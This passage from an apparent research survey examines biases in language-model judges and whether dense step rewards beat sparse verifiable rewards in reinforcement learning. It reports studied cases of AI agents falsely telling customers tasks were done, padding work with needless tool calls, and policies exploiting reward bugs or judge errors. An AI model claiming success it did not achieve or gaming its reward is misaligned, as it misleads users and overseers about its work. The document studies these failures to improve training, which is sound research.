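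That measure can miss order effects that cancel out across pairs. Suppose a judge picks the answer shown first in both orders for 20% of pairs, and the answer shown second in both orders for another 20%. Its net bias is zero, but its verdict depends on the order in 40% of pairs. *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (2026) counts these reversals, using 1,200 pairs of summaries for each of four judges. When the judges had to pick a winner, the reversal rate ranged from 24% for GPT-OSS-120B to 53% for DeepSeek-V3.1, compared with an expected 50% for a judge that chose at random.

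The size of the bias also depends on the task. Claude Haiku 4.5 had a modest bias of 0.041 on MT-Bench. But in *BayesJudge* (2026), which used summaries, its verdict depended on the order for 908 pairs. It chose the summary shown second in both orders for 794 of those pairs, and the one shown first in both orders for only one. A developer therefore has to measure order bias on the task at hand.

Averaging over both orders cancels a constant preference for one position, but it takes twice as many judgments. Another option is to discard pairs for which the judge's preference changes when the order is swapped. Tu, Sun and colleagues did this in *Online Preference-based Reinforcement Learning with Self-augmented Feedback from Large Language Model* and raised the accuracy of their labels for robot movements from 58% to 65%, although they measured accuracy during training.

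Scoring one answer at a time doesn't fully avoid the problem, because the order of the grading criteria in the prompt also affects the scores. *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (2026) found that switching from a fixed order to a balanced mixture of orders changed the top-ranked response in 21% to 38% of cases, even for GPT-OSS-120B, the least biased judge in the study. Shuffling the criteria and averaging over several prompts turns this bias into random error, but it didn't always bring the scores closer to human ratings, since the other biases remained.

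Swapping works well for candidate actions in the same state because they have no natural order. But if a judge that reads a whole finished attempt is more lenient about early steps than late ones, the developer can't find out by shuffling the steps, because the attempt wouldn't make sense out of order.

### Longer answers and busier agents

Early judges were known for preferring long answers, but this seems to have changed. Norman and colleagues measured the correlation between the difference in length of two answers and the judge's verdict, and found it was below 0.011 for all 21 judges. However, they tested only one prompt for comparing answers, and the correlation doesn't separate the effect of length from that of quality. If the longer answers happened to be worse, a judge's preferences for length and quality could cancel out.

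For agents, judges' preference for extra activity is more worrying. *Aligning Agents via Planning* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) found that judges often penalised an agent for answering a simple question directly and rewarded one that made unnecessary tool calls first. The judges also rewarded an agent for retrying after an error, even when it repeated the same failed call.

In step ratings, this would give credit to actions that achieve nothing. A rubric can assign redundant calls a low score, but the judge still has to identify them. A program can catch exact repeats more reliably by comparing each call with the earlier ones.

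### Judges and their own relatives

A judge may prefer its own answers because they are better, so a test for self-preference bias has to control for quality. *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* (2026) does this with pairs of answers of equal quality. Of 20 models, 8 favoured their own answers, 9 favoured the other model's, and 3 were close to neutral. On a scale where zero means no bias, scores ranged from +0.31 for LongCat-Flash-Chat to −0.23 for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

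*The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) instead compares a judge's ranking of its own answer with other judges' rankings of it. On medical questions, every judge ranked its own answer higher than the other judges did. Even Qwen did so, though its answers came first in fewer than 1% of judgments. Hiding the models' names removed only about 8% of the bias, so the judges were mostly responding to something in the answers themselves.

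Familiar wording doesn't seem to fully explain why judges favor their own answers. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) compares answers that are similarly predictable to the judge. Among the most predictable answers, the self-preference ratio was still 1.48 on programming tasks, where 1 means no bias, but only 1.03 on health questions. The judges used detailed rubrics, so rubrics don't remove the bias either.

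Hard evidence may reduce judges' favouritism towards their own model families. *BAITBENCH* (Prasad, Anto and colleagues, 2026) asked judges whether agents had cheated on machine-learning tasks, and showed them how the agents' solutions scored on hidden data. A large drop in the hidden score leaves less room for a judge's preferences. The study compared how lenient the Claude and GPT judges were towards agents from their own families, and used agents from unrelated families to correct for general strictness. The effects were −0.8 percentage points for Claude and +2.5 for GPT, and neither was statistically distinguishable from zero.

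When a judge comes from the same model family as the policy, its bias distorts the reward by raising the ratings of some steps more than others, such as steps whose reasoning is written in a style the judge tends to rate highly. The part of the bias that raises all ratings equally does no harm.

A panel of judges from several model families reduces this bias, as long as no family dominates. Panels also reduce errors that their members make independently. If three judges are each right 70% of the time, the majority is right 78% of the time when their errors are independent, but only 70% when they all make the same errors. High agreement within a panel therefore doesn't prove that it is accurate.

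### "Your refund has been processed"

AI customer-service agents sometimes tell the customer that everything is done when the database shows that it isn't. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) studied 9,876 attempts by agents from eight model families on tau2-bench, a simulated service desk. Of the 1,730 failures, 616 ended with a false claim of success.

Advani then tested whether five judges could tell these false successes from real ones, using a set of 295 attempts that also included honest failures. The test used five prompts, including a checklist and an instruction to go through the attempt turn by turn. The best AUROC was 0.64, from Claude Sonnet 4.5 with the agent's closing message removed. Giving it the full task specification instead produced 0.63.

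The judges' bias was even clearer when Advani compared false successes with honest failures. Neither group had completed the task, so an unbiased judge should have scored around 0.5. The judges scored between 0.18 and 0.30, which means they usually considered the false successes more complete. Confident wording raised the "completed" score by 0.27 to 0.36 on a scale from 0 to 1. Averaging the judges' scores wouldn't have helped much, because the judges shared the bias.

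Newer judges do better on tau2-bench as a whole. In Gan and colleagues' tests, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 0.79 and Claude Sonnet 5 scored 0.85. These results aren't directly comparable with those for older judges, because the tests included honest failures, where the agent often admits that it couldn't do what the customer wanted.

Telling a judge to check each step can greatly improve its detection of errors that are visible in the record. In *trajectory-judge*, Mohammadi (2026) copied correct attempts at simple support-desk tasks and inserted one error into each copy. A 14-billion-parameter judge that saw only the customer's request and the final reply flagged 34% to 76% of the copies, depending on which of four kinds of error they contained. But these errors didn't change the reply, so the judge saw the same text as in the correct attempts and flagged those just as often, which means it couldn't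 detect the errors at all. The same model caught every error and raised no false alarms in 100 correct attempts when it was given the full record and told to check every step.

Advani's turn-by-turn prompt didn't work nearly as well, probably because real failures are messier than a single inserted error. For example, an agent may fail by leaving out an action, in which case there is no faulty step to find.

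A judge biased toward reports of success would overrate a step that ends with "the bug is fixed" and underrate one that ends with "the test still fails". The second step may be much more useful, because the agent then knows to keep looking.

### Bunched scores and poor calibration

Judges that give numbers often use only part of the scale. Wahi (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle*, had a judge rate the code in 54 directories from 1 to 5. The judge gave mostly 4s and 5s, and its ratings differed from the reference scores by 0.96 points on average, slightly more than the 0.92 that would have resulted from giving every directory a 3. Human engineers had scored 15 of the directories and a model tuned to match them had scored the rest, so this is only partly a comparison with people. Over six rounds, rewriting the rubric soon stopped helping. Fixing the order in which the judge wrote the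 parts of its output was the only change that reliably helped.

Subtracting the group's average rating removes uniform leniency, but if the ratings are bunched together, dividing by their standard deviation can amplify noise. Suppose a judge rates seven actions 8 and one action 7, and the system normalises the ratings as GRPO normalises rewards. The standard deviation is only 0.33, so the action rated 7 gets an advantage of −2.65 and the others get +0.38. If the judge would have given that action an 8 on a second rating, the advantage with the largest magnitude in the group is due to noise.

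A judge is calibrated if its probabilities match how often success occurs. For example, about 70% of the states it gives a 70% chance of success should lead to success. Poor calibration distorts the size of a step's contribution. Suppose a step raises the true chance of success from 0.5 to 0.6, but the judge is overconfident about promising states and gives 0.5 before the step and 0.9 after it. The step then appears to add 0.4 instead of 0.1.

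With enough labelled attempts, a developer can fit a curve that converts the judge's scores into observed success rates. If attempts scored 0.9 succeed 60% of the time, the curve converts 0.9 to 0.6. But Gan and colleagues point out that a curve that only rises can't change which of two attempts scores higher, so it can't fix a bad ranking.

They also calculated what share of attempts each judge could reject automatically while keeping the error rate among the rejected attempts below 10%, with 95% confidence. For GPT-5.6 Sol, the share was 70% on web tasks and zero on tau2-bench. A developer would need fresh labels to recalibrate a judge for each kind of task, and for some tasks recalibration wouldn't be enough.

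### Long histories

Everything relevant to rating an answer usually fits on one page, but to rate step 40 of a task, a judge has to keep track of what the user asked at step 1, whether the user changed the request at step 15, and what the tools returned in between.

Wang and colleagues built Plan-RewardBench to test judges on 1,171 pairs of attempts by agents with tools, covering planning, recovery from errors, refusing unsafe requests, and situations where no tool can help. Each pair contains a good attempt and a plausible but worse one. Some of the worse attempts are natural mistakes, and others are edited versions of good attempts. Judges see each pair in both orders, and their accuracy is averaged over the two. Qwen-Plus did best overall, at 70%, where guessing gets 50%. GPT-5 had the highest score on unsafe requests, at 85%, but got only 46% on the harder multi-turn planning tasks.

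A panel of three language models produced the labels, with further checks. Two people compared 291 of the pairs and agreed well with each other, but the paper's agreement figures don't show how often these two people agreed with the panel. Some of the judges' apparent errors may therefore be disagreements with other language models.

The paper reports that accuracy is fairly stable below 4,000 tokens and drops sharply above 32,000, where several judges do worse than guessing. The results by number of turns look quite different:

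| Turns | Accuracy of language-model judges | Accuracy of reward models that output one score |
|---|---|---|
| 1–5 | 60.2% | 56.8% |
| 6–15 | 62.5% | 58.0% |
| 16–20 | 71.8% | 64.8% |
| 21–30 | 64.2% | 57.8% |
| 31 or more | 65.8% | 52.0% |

The language-model judges were more accurate on the attempts with the most turns than on those with the fewest, yet their accuracy collapsed above 32,000 tokens. Both results can hold because turns and tokens measure different things. The longest attempt has about 30,000 tokens, but a judge that compares two attempts has to read both, so its input can exceed 32,000. The collapse must still rest on few examples, because the average attempt is below 7,000 tokens in every category. The benchmark is good evidence that judging agents is hard at any length, but weaker evidence that judges fail beyond a particular length.

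Wang and colleagues report that when a user changed a request partway through, weak judges often rewarded the agent for completing the original plan. This error is especially relevant to step ratings because each step looked competent but served a goal the user had abandoned. Repeating the current request next to each step in the prompt might help, though Wang and colleagues didn't test this.

### Hidden states and late consequences

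The record of an attempt is also incomplete. *Reinforcement Learning in GUI Agents* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of agents that operate graphical interfaces, notes that a screenshot may not show files, databases, network connections or application memory. For example, a click on "Save" can look the same whether or not the program saved the file.

Before any special training, Gan and colleagues' small judge had an AUROC of 0.98 on a set of simple web tasks, but 0.53 on code repairs, where hidden tests decided the outcome and the record never included their results. Fine-tuning on labelled examples raised the code-repair score only to 0.65. Averaging more ratings of the same record can't supply the missing evidence.

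Some of the evidence a judge needs doesn't exist yet when it rates an action. For example, the agent may later need a file it has just overwritten. Hu and colleagues put typical tasks at 50 to 200 steps, so that need may arise many steps later. Rating the action after the attempt ends avoids this guesswork but lets luck affect the rating.

### Letting the judge look

A judge with tools can at least inspect the present state. Shi, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *AJ-Bench* on 155 tasks and 516 attempts, covering web research, files and databases, and office software. For the file, database and office tasks, they replayed the agent's actions to recreate the final state, and the judge could open files, run queries or look at the screen. For research tasks, it could search the web. The judge then decided whether each attempt, or each item in a research answer, was correct.

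| Judge | F1 without tools | F1 with tools |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini, low reasoning effort | 59.0 | 72.4 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 64.5 | 77.3 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 75.1 | Not tested |

Tools improved both judges, GPT-5 mini and DeepSeek-V3.2, by about 13 points. The largest gains were on presentations, at 31 and 25 points, where a description of the agent's clicks is a poor substitute for seeing the slides. The gains on databases were only 2 and 6 points. Gemini 3 Pro without tools still beat GPT-5 mini with them, so a better model can make up for some missing evidence. For comparison, a judge that always answers yes gets an F1 of 67 if half the attempts are correct.

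More reasoning helped less reliably. GPT-5 mini with tools scored 72.4 at low reasoning effort, 76.0 at medium and 73.8 at high. DeepSeek-V3.2 did about equally well with and without reasoning. Allowing the judge more rounds of inspection did help, especially the first few.

AJ-Bench mostly tests verdicts on finished work. To rate each step this way, the system would have to save or recreate the environment after every action, and keep the judge's own actions from changing the agent's copy. The judge could then check whether the file was saved, but it would still have to predict whether saving it helps.

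### Rating work the judge couldn't do

A judge can sometimes check a solution it couldn't have found, for instance by running the code. Without a tool or a reference answer, it may have to solve the problem itself to know which answer is right. Norman and colleagues' results fit this explanation. On JudgeBench, where judges pick the objectively correct answer to hard questions, Gemini 3.1 Pro matched the label 96% of the time and Llama 3.3 70B matched it 66% of the time, with 50% expected from guessing. On MT-Bench, where the labels are human preferences, the same two models matched 85% and 84% of the time.

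The weaker judges were less consistent on the hard questions too. In 8% of MT-Bench pairs and 25% of JudgeBench pairs, Llama 3.3 70B reversed its verdict when the two answers switched places. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro were more consistent on JudgeBench than on MT-Bench. When a judge can't tell which answer is right, irrelevant features such as position probably influence its verdict more.

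Giving a judge a reference answer removes much of its need to solve the problem, but may not remove its other biases. *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias* (2026), a study of judges that read images as well as text, found self-preference both with and without references. References are also less useful for rating steps than for rating final answers. A judge can't tell from a final answer of 42 whether step 12 was sensible. A worked solution covers only one route, so a judge that compares every step with it may give low ratings to a policy that finds a better route.

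## Do dense ratings beat a sparse verifiable reward?

A language model's ratings can speed up training even if some are wrong, as long as they are right often enough where the final reward gives no guidance. The best test is to train the same policy twice and change only the reward. Few experiments are that well controlled, and many measure only how quickly the policy reaches a given success rate or only its final success rate, though both matter.

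"Dense" also has two meanings in this research. A dense reward may score each step, or it may give the whole attempt a finer score than pass or fail, such as partial credit for a wrong answer. Either kind can produce an update when every attempt in a group fails, but a score for the whole attempt doesn't show which step went wrong.

### A robot learns faster

The robot experiment in *LLM-as-a-Verifier* (July 2026) varies only the reward. It uses a single simulated task and the policy π0, a model that turns camera images and an instruction into robot movements. The learning algorithm is soft actor-critic, which learns Q-values from stored attempts.

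After each attempt, the judge (Qwen 3.6 35B) gets the instruction and ten frames from the recording. It rates on a 20-level scale how far the robot had got by each frame. The system takes the probability-weighted average of the levels, averages that over three repeats, and rescales it to between 0 and 1. The resulting progress score $\rho_t$ goes into the reward:

$$r'_t = r_t + \lambda\rho_t$$

The comparison uses a weight of $\lambda = 1$ and five training runs per reward. The policy needed about 1.8 times as many environment steps with the sparse reward as with progress scores to reach any given success rate between 20% and 60%. After 1.5 million steps, its average success rate was 69% with the sparse reward and 76% with progress scores. With so few runs, the difference in final success is less certain than the difference in speed, which held across that whole range of success rates.

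By default, the system adds progress scores only to successful attempts, so they can spread credit over the steps of those attempts but can't help the robot achieve its first success. The scores also aren't potential-based, so a robot that pauses just short of the goal before succeeding collects a high score at every step of the pause, as in the finish-or-wait task. This wouldn't show in the success rate, because a slow success still counts.

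It is also unclear how well the score measures progress. Its rank correlation with the step number was 0.97 on robot videos, but simply counting steps would give a correlation of 1. On command-line tasks, the correlation was 0.85 for successful attempts and 0.77 for failed ones. So the score also rises through most failed attempts, perhaps partly because they get longer with each step.

The same paper tests GRPO with Qwen3-8B on the MATH dataset of competition problems. Gemini 2.5 Flash compares the 16 attempts in each group in a tournament, and the system adds the standardised result to the correctness reward with a weight of 0.1. Each attempt gets a single score, which is finer than correct or incorrect but doesn't rate individual steps. Adding this score cut the updates needed to reach a given accuracy by about 10% over three runs. The paper doesn't claim higher final accuracy, and it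 leaves step ratings for multi-turn agents, where credit assignment is hardest, to future work.

### Partial credit

Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues found a much larger difference in *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (August 2026). They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on one AIME problem, which asks for the number of integer solutions to an equation. The sparse reward was 1 for the right answer, 117, and 0 for anything else.

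For the dense reward, a 32-billion-parameter judge checked each finished attempt for five milestones from the solution. Their values rose from 0.05 for a correct set-up to 0.25 for the last correction, and totalled 0.6. The right answer still earned 1. The answer 118, which comes from forgetting that last correction, earned 0.6. Attempts lost points for repeating steps without making progress or leaving out the final answer box.

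Clay and colleagues also prepared two altered versions of the model, one trained beforehand to give the right answer more often and one trained to avoid it:

| Starting model | Success before training | After sparse reward | After dense reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained towards the answer | 26.6% | 85.9% | 86.7% |
| Unaltered | 3.9% | 10.2% | 92.2% |
| Trained away from the answer | 0% | 0% | 0% |

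The dense reward made a large difference to the unaltered model and almost none to the model that already succeeded a quarter of the time. In the third case, the average dense reward rose to about 0.6 while success stayed at zero. The wrong answer 118 receives a reward of 0.6, so the policy may have converged on that nearly correct answer.

This is close to a best case for dense rewards, because the judge had the solution, the milestones were specific to the problem, and the policy was trained and tested on that same problem. Clay and colleagues don't say how many times they repeated the training, which matters because the sparse result is a little surprising. At a success rate of 3.9%, a group of eight attempts contains at least one success 27% of the time, so the policy should have had something to learn from.

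In the paper's other task, the policy had to produce a particular film quotation. Qwen2-7B produced it 3.5% of the time before training and reached 99.9% with the sparse reward, after making no progress for about 40 updates. Qwen3-1.7B started at 0.5% and reached 10% with the sparse reward, but 49% with a dense reward based on the number of wrong letters. Qwen3-8B never produced the quotation before training and didn't learn it with either reward. The paper concludes that dense rewards can teach behaviour the model almost never shows. Its results support this for rare behaviour, but not for behaviour absent from the initial samples.

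### An expert rubric for search queries

A finer score doesn't help if it measures the wrong thing. Bansal, Amer and colleagues at Vanguard, an investment company, wanted to train search tools for financial documents. Their paper, *Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning in Non-Verifiable Domains* (2026), reports an experiment on Natural Questions, a public set of general-knowledge questions, instead. The policy, Qwen3-1.7B, rewrites each question as a search query, and GRPO compares eight rewrites at a time.

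Experts graded about 100 rewrites and explained their grades. The researchers turned the explanations into a rubric with four criteria: keeping the question's intent, naming the important people and things, being specific, and being well formed. During training, a judge scores each rewrite from 0 to 2 on every criterion. The rubric supplies 15% to 45% of the reward, and a graded measure of the search results supplies the rest.

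The table shows how often the top three documents contained the answer. The middle column shows how many groups of rewrites, sampled before training, contained any difference in reward.

| Training reward | Groups with differing rewards | Answer in top three |
|---|---|---|
| None (search with the original question) | – | 71.9% |
| Answer found or not | 6.5% | 68.0% |
| Graded search results | 41.4% | 71.9% |
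| Graded search results and rubric | 44–45% | 73.6–74.0% |

Grading the search results gave GRPO a learning signal in six times as many groups, but the trained policy's rewrites only matched the original question. Adding the rubric provided a signal in few additional groups, but only rewrites from a policy trained with it beat the original question. The rubric also made the policy less dependent on the exact measure used in training. A policy trained to get the answer into the top ten documents scored 69.0% on the top three when trained without the rubric and about 73.6% with it.

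Most groups that gave no signal came from easy questions. Bansal and colleagues found that all eight rewrites failed in 18% of groups. If only 6.5% of groups contained both successes and failures, all eight rewrites must have succeeded in about three-quarters of all groups. A graded reward can still distinguish between those successes, for example by how high the answer ranks.

The comparison with the pass-or-fail reward isn't quite fair, because the researchers replaced groups whose rewards were all identical only in the runs with dense rewards. This doesn't affect the comparison between the two dense rewards. The researchers ran each setting once, but three different weights for the rubric gave nearly the same result, which is reassuring.

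### When density should help

Suppose a task has ten steps with two options each, and only one sequence of choices succeeds. A random policy succeeds once in 1,024 attempts on average. If the steps don't depend on each other and a perfect judge marks each one right or wrong, a single attempt reveals the whole solution. With 20 steps, the policy needs about a million attempts without the judge and still one with it.

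Step supervision's apparent exponential advantage here comes from finding the first success. Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025) proved in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* that as tasks get longer, learning from outcomes needs at most polynomially more data than learning from steps, if the data cover good behaviour well enough. The ten-step policy's data don't meet that condition until it happens to find the solution. The theorem weakens the claim that long tasks always require step scores, though the scores can still be useful because a polynomial factor can mean much more data in practice.

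Random errors reduce the advantage of step ratings. If a judge labels steps as good or bad and gets a share $p$ of the labels wrong at random, the average difference in ratings between good and bad steps shrinks by a factor of $1-2p$. Detecting that difference then takes roughly $1/(1-2p)^2$ times as many ratings, which is 2.8 times as many with 20% errors and 25 times with 40%. Extra ratings can offset these random errors, but they don't correct systematic bias in the judge.

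When a policy already succeeds about half the time, nearly every group of eight attempts contains both successes and failures. The outcome reward then gives a correct signal without extra computation, so ratings can add little and must be quite accurate to improve on it. Inaccurate ratings can still do as much harm as they would if success were rare.

Experiments with small grid games fit this pattern. Wang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *When LLM Reward Design Fails*, had Claude Haiku 4.5 write reward functions as code, which then ran during training without further calls to a language model. In some runs, the model revised its code up to three times after seeing the results of short practice runs. The researchers trained small PPO agents ten times in each setting:

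- In DoorKey-8×8, the agent has to find a key, open a door and reach a goal. It succeeded 2.3% of the time with the sparse reward alone and 97.6% with the revised code.
- In the smaller DoorKey-5×5, it succeeded 99.8% of the time with the sparse reward. The first version of the code lowered this to 85.3%, and the revised version brought it back to 99.7%.
- In LavaGap, which requires only crossing a room without touching lava, success was 64.4% with the sparse reward, 38.2% with the first version and 54.4% with the revised one.

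The LavaGap results varied a lot between runs, so it is fairly clear that the first version did harm but uncertain whether the revised version did. A common fault in the generated code was a bonus that the agent could collect repeatedly. The revised versions also had up to 1,500 practice episodes beyond the usual 3,000, though that hardly explains a rise from 2% to 98%.

The share of problems on which a language model fails every attempt indicates how much room there is for dense rewards. *VeriGate* (Agrawal, Liu and Huang, 2026) reports that this share was 46% on MATH and 83% on the harder DAPO-MATH set for Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct. One pass of GRPO training over the data reduced it only to 40% and 78%. A model nearly five times larger started at 42% and 79%, so scale alone didn't solve the problem either. The paper introduces a method for groups of attempts that all fail.

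### Keeping the checker in charge

DeepSeek's developers decided against using process reward models to train DeepSeek-R1, the reasoning model they released in January 2025. They found it hard to define a step in general reasoning and to tell whether a step was correct, because automatic labels were unreliable and human labels didn't scale. They also expected a learned reward model to lead to reward hacking, and retraining it would have taken more computation and complicated the system.

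Some of this has changed. Agents that use tools act in turns, which are natural steps. Prompted judges need no labelled steps and are better than the models available then. Reward hacking is still a danger, so some newer methods limit when step scores count.

VeriGate uses step scores only when every attempt in a group fails. If the group is mixed, it performs an ordinary GRPO update. If all attempts succeed, there is no update. In an all-failed group, a process reward model scores each step, and step $j$ of attempt $i$ gets credit for its own score and all later ones:

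$$c_{i,j} = \sum_{k=j}^{S_i} r_{i,k}$$

Here $S_i$ is the number of steps in the attempt. VeriGate then subtracts the average of all the sums in the group from each sum and divides by their standard deviation, which gives each step its own advantage.

Agrawal and colleagues trained two sizes of Qwen2.5-Instruct on mathematics and tested them on six benchmarks. They report average improvements over GRPO of about 20% for the 1.5-billion-parameter model and 12% for the 7-billion-parameter model. These figures are averages of the relative gains on each benchmark, so one more correct answer on the 30 problems of AIME 2024 counts as a 50% improvement for the larger model on that benchmark. Average accuracy rose by 3.0 percentage points for the smaller model and 1.6 for the larger one. The paper doesn't report how much the results varied across training runs.

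The averages for the smaller model show where the gain came from:

| Training method | Average accuracy on six benchmarks |
|---|---|
| GRPO | 24.8% |
| Dr. GRPO, a variant of GRPO without step scores | 26.6% |
| One combined step score per attempt, replacing the checker | 10.0% |
| One combined step score per attempt, only in all-failed groups | 26.7% |
| Credit for each step, without the checker | 21.7% |
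| VeriGate without credit for later steps | 25.3% |
| VeriGate | 27.8% |

Replacing the checker with step scores worked very badly. Using the same combined scores only in groups where every attempt failed raised accuracy from 10.0% to 26.7%, so this restriction mattered far more than giving each step its own credit. Dr. GRPO, which uses no step scores, scored only 1.2 points below VeriGate, and most of that gap comes from one benchmark.

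Adding each step's score to the later ones may also favour long solutions. If every step scores 0.8, the first step of a ten-step solution gets a sum of 8 and the first step of a five-step solution gets 4. Agrawal and colleagues prove that the advantages don't change if all the sums for a problem rise by the same amount. But a judge that scores every step 0.1 too high adds 1 to the first sum and 0.5 to the second, so this error does change the advantages.

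They also trained the smaller model only on problems that it failed on every attempt after a first round of GRPO. When these problems came from MATH, the average benchmark score was 14.9% with GRPO and 24.7% with VeriGate. The dense step scores clearly helped where the outcome reward was almost always zero. But the policy solved under 2% of these hard problems, so the step scores improved its results on other problems without making the hard ones solvable.

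### Removing the bonus for wrong answers

*Process Rewards for Outcome-Guided Reasoning Steps in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (Rezaei Ravari, Lehmann and Vahdati, 2026) proposes PROGRS, a method that uses step scores on every problem but changes how they apply to wrong answers. A process reward model scores each step, and PROGRS combines the scores into one process score per attempt, with a penalty when neighbouring steps get very different scores. It then subtracts the average process score of the wrong attempts in the group from each wrong attempt's score. Correct attempts keep their full score. PROGRS multiplies the resulting scores by a weight and adds them to the usual GRPO advantage.

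In one example, a fluent but wrong solution to a maximisation problem assumes without justification that four variables are equal. It gets a process score of 0.736. Subtracting the average score of the wrong attempts in its group, 0.643, reduces its bonus to 0.093.

Rezaei Ravari and colleagues argue that the subtraction leaves the average update unchanged and only makes it less noisy. That would be true if they subtracted the same number from every attempt, but they subtract it only from wrong ones. Averaged over attempts, the direction that makes the wrong attempts more likely is $\nabla P(\text{wrong})$, which isn't zero. If correct attempts have an average process score of $\mu_c$ and wrong ones $\mu_w$, then adding the raw scores contributes, apart from differences within each class,

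$$\mu_c\nabla P(\text{correct}) + \mu_w\nabla P(\text{wrong}) = (\mu_c - \mu_w)\nabla P(\text{correct})$$

because the two probabilities sum to 1. The subtraction removes $\mu_w$. The average score for wrong attempts was 0.56. If correct ones averaged 0.80, the subtraction would raise the push towards correct answers from 0.24 to 0.80. Some of the method's benefit may therefore come from extra weight on correctness and not from finer judgments about wrong attempts.

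The subtraction seems to matter. With Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B and eight attempts per problem, PROGRS reached 74.9% accuracy on MATH-500 with the subtraction and 67.8% without it. Outcome-only training with DAPO reached 68.4% with eight attempts and 69.7% with sixteen. The figures are averages over ten runs, but it's unclear from the paper whether these are separate training runs or repeated evaluations of one model.

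Four other ways of using the step scores reached 61% to 66% on MATH-500 with four attempts per problem, compared with 74% for PROGRS. All four also scored below outcome-only training, although that baseline learned from eight attempts per problem.

The results for a 7-billion-parameter policy are mixed. PROGRS beat the better outcome-only baseline on MATH-500, 81.5% to 77.3%, and by smaller margins on two other benchmarks. It lost on AMC 2023, 57% to 66%, and was slightly behind on both AIME sets. Dense scores may help a stronger policy less, but the nine-point loss on AMC suggests they can also hurt performance.

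### Step rewards without a judge

For some tasks, a program can score every step. *Verifiable Process Rewards for Agentic Reasoning* (Yuan, Xu and colleagues, 2026) does this with solvers for three puzzles. In Sokoban, where the player pushes boxes onto targets, a search program finds the shortest solutions. A move in one of these solutions earns +1, any other legal move 0, and an illegal move −1. For Sudoku, the program uses the known solution and gives priority to the cells that are easiest to determine. For Minesweeper, it uses the visible numbers to calculate the probability of a mine in each square.

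At each turn, the policy (Qwen3-4B) proposes four actions. The solver scores them, the update compares their scores, and the game continues from one of the best. Each action gets credit only for its own score, since that score already accounts for later turns.

| Training method | Sokoban solved | Sudoku solved | Minesweeper solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.2% | 0% | 0.2% |
| GRPO with the outcome reward | 12.2% | 29.0% | 4.2% |
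| VinePPO, which estimates step values from sampled continuations | 6.8% | 0% | 3.0% |
| Step rewards from a solver | 28.4% | 80.6% | 32.6% |

These are large improvements in final success, averaged over five evaluations of 100 games. The evaluations don't show how much results would vary between training runs, and the methods didn't use equal amounts of computation. VinePPO probably failed at Sudoku because the policy almost never finished a puzzle from any position, so the sampled continuations all looked equally bad. A solver avoids this problem because its scores don't depend on the policy's ability.

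The solver also steers the policy towards better positions by choosing which action to carry out, so the reward isn't the only difference. A simpler version without the four-way comparison or the steering solved 22.6% of the Sokoban puzzles, still well above GRPO's 12.2%.

Yuan and colleagues then made the solver unreliable by randomly swapping the rewards for good moves and other legal moves, while keeping the penalty for illegal moves accurate. Sokoban success fell from 28.4% to 14.6% with a 20% chance of a swap and to 16.8% with a 40% chance. The difference between those two results is within the variation between evaluations. At both error rates, the step rewards kept only a small lead over the outcome reward. A language-model judge can easily make that many mistakes; SeekJudge, for instance, missed two-thirds of the wrong steps in attempts that people had labelled.

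Most tasks don't have a solver, so the researchers also tried a language model in its place. On the customer-service benchmark tau2-bench, DeepSeek V4 Flash proposed good actions for each situation, and the policy (Qwen3-8B) earned a reward for matching them, so no judge had to score the actions numerically.

| Tasks | No training | GRPO with the outcome reward | Matching the stronger model |
|---|---|---|---|
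| Airline, new tasks | 26.1% | 34.8% | 46.4% |
| Retail, new tasks | 41.5% | 43.4% | 55.3% |
| Telecom, not used in training | 20.2% | 13.5% | 22.5% |

The airline and retail test sets contain only 23 and 53 tasks, with three attempts at each, but the gains are consistent. Some of the benefit may come from copying a stronger model rather than from better credit assignment. The same applies to the puzzles, where a developer could train the policy directly on the solver's moves. Yuan and colleagues didn't compare their method with such imitation, which is the obvious baseline when a good solver or expert is available.

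### Does the saving cover the cost?

If a dense reward cuts the number of updates by a factor of $s$, it saves computation only if each update uses less than $s$ times as much computation as before. For the robot, where the factor was 1.8, each update must therefore use less than 80% more. On a real robot, practice also takes time and wears out the machine, so the computation for judge calls could matter little by comparison.

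*LLM-as-a-Verifier* reports a factor of 1.1 for GRPO, so the judge can add only 10% to the compute for each update before the saving is gone. The first round of its tournament takes 16 comparisons for a group of 16 attempts, or 1,024 for an update of 64 groups. Each comparison covers two attempts, so the judge reads at least twice as much text as the policy writes, not counting the later rounds or the analysis the judge writes. This very likely adds more than 10%.

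PROGRS claims better results with fewer attempts, but acknowledges that its comparison doesn't fully count the computation used to score steps. Processing a token takes about 2 operations per model parameter, and training on it takes about 6. A policy with 1.5 billion parameters therefore uses about 12 billion operations to generate a token and train on it. Scoring the token with a 7-billion-parameter process reward model takes another 14 billion. By this rough estimate, eight scored attempts take slightly more computation than sixteen unscored ones. On the smaller model, PROGRS was still more accurate than outcome-only training with sixteen attempts, so it may be worth using for its accuracy, but not to save computation.

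Scoring only the all-failed groups, as VeriGate does, takes less compute. On MATH, the smaller model would need step scores for about 46% of problems at the start of training and fewer later. On DAPO-MATH, it would still need them for more than three-quarters of problems after a full pass over the data.

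## What does a policy learn from its judge's mistakes?

Most of a judge's errors never affect training, because the policy never writes anything that triggers them. Others are rare at first but become common, because each undeserved high rating makes the policy more likely to repeat the answer that received it. Wahi saw a crude version of this while tuning a judge's prompt. A second language model rewrote the judge's instructions, and the system kept whichever version produced ratings closest to the reference scores. One rewrite replaced the whole rubric with a placeholder. The judge then gave no usable ratings, so the software filled in a 3 for everything. Those 3s were slightly closer to the reference scores than the earlier ratings, so the system kept the version with no rubric.

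Averaging reduces random errors in a judge's ratings, but optimisation favours whichever errors raise the score. Several 2026 studies examine how this happens in reinforcement learning, mostly with judges whose errors the researchers had measured or deliberately introduced beforehand.

### Predicting which flaw the policy exploits

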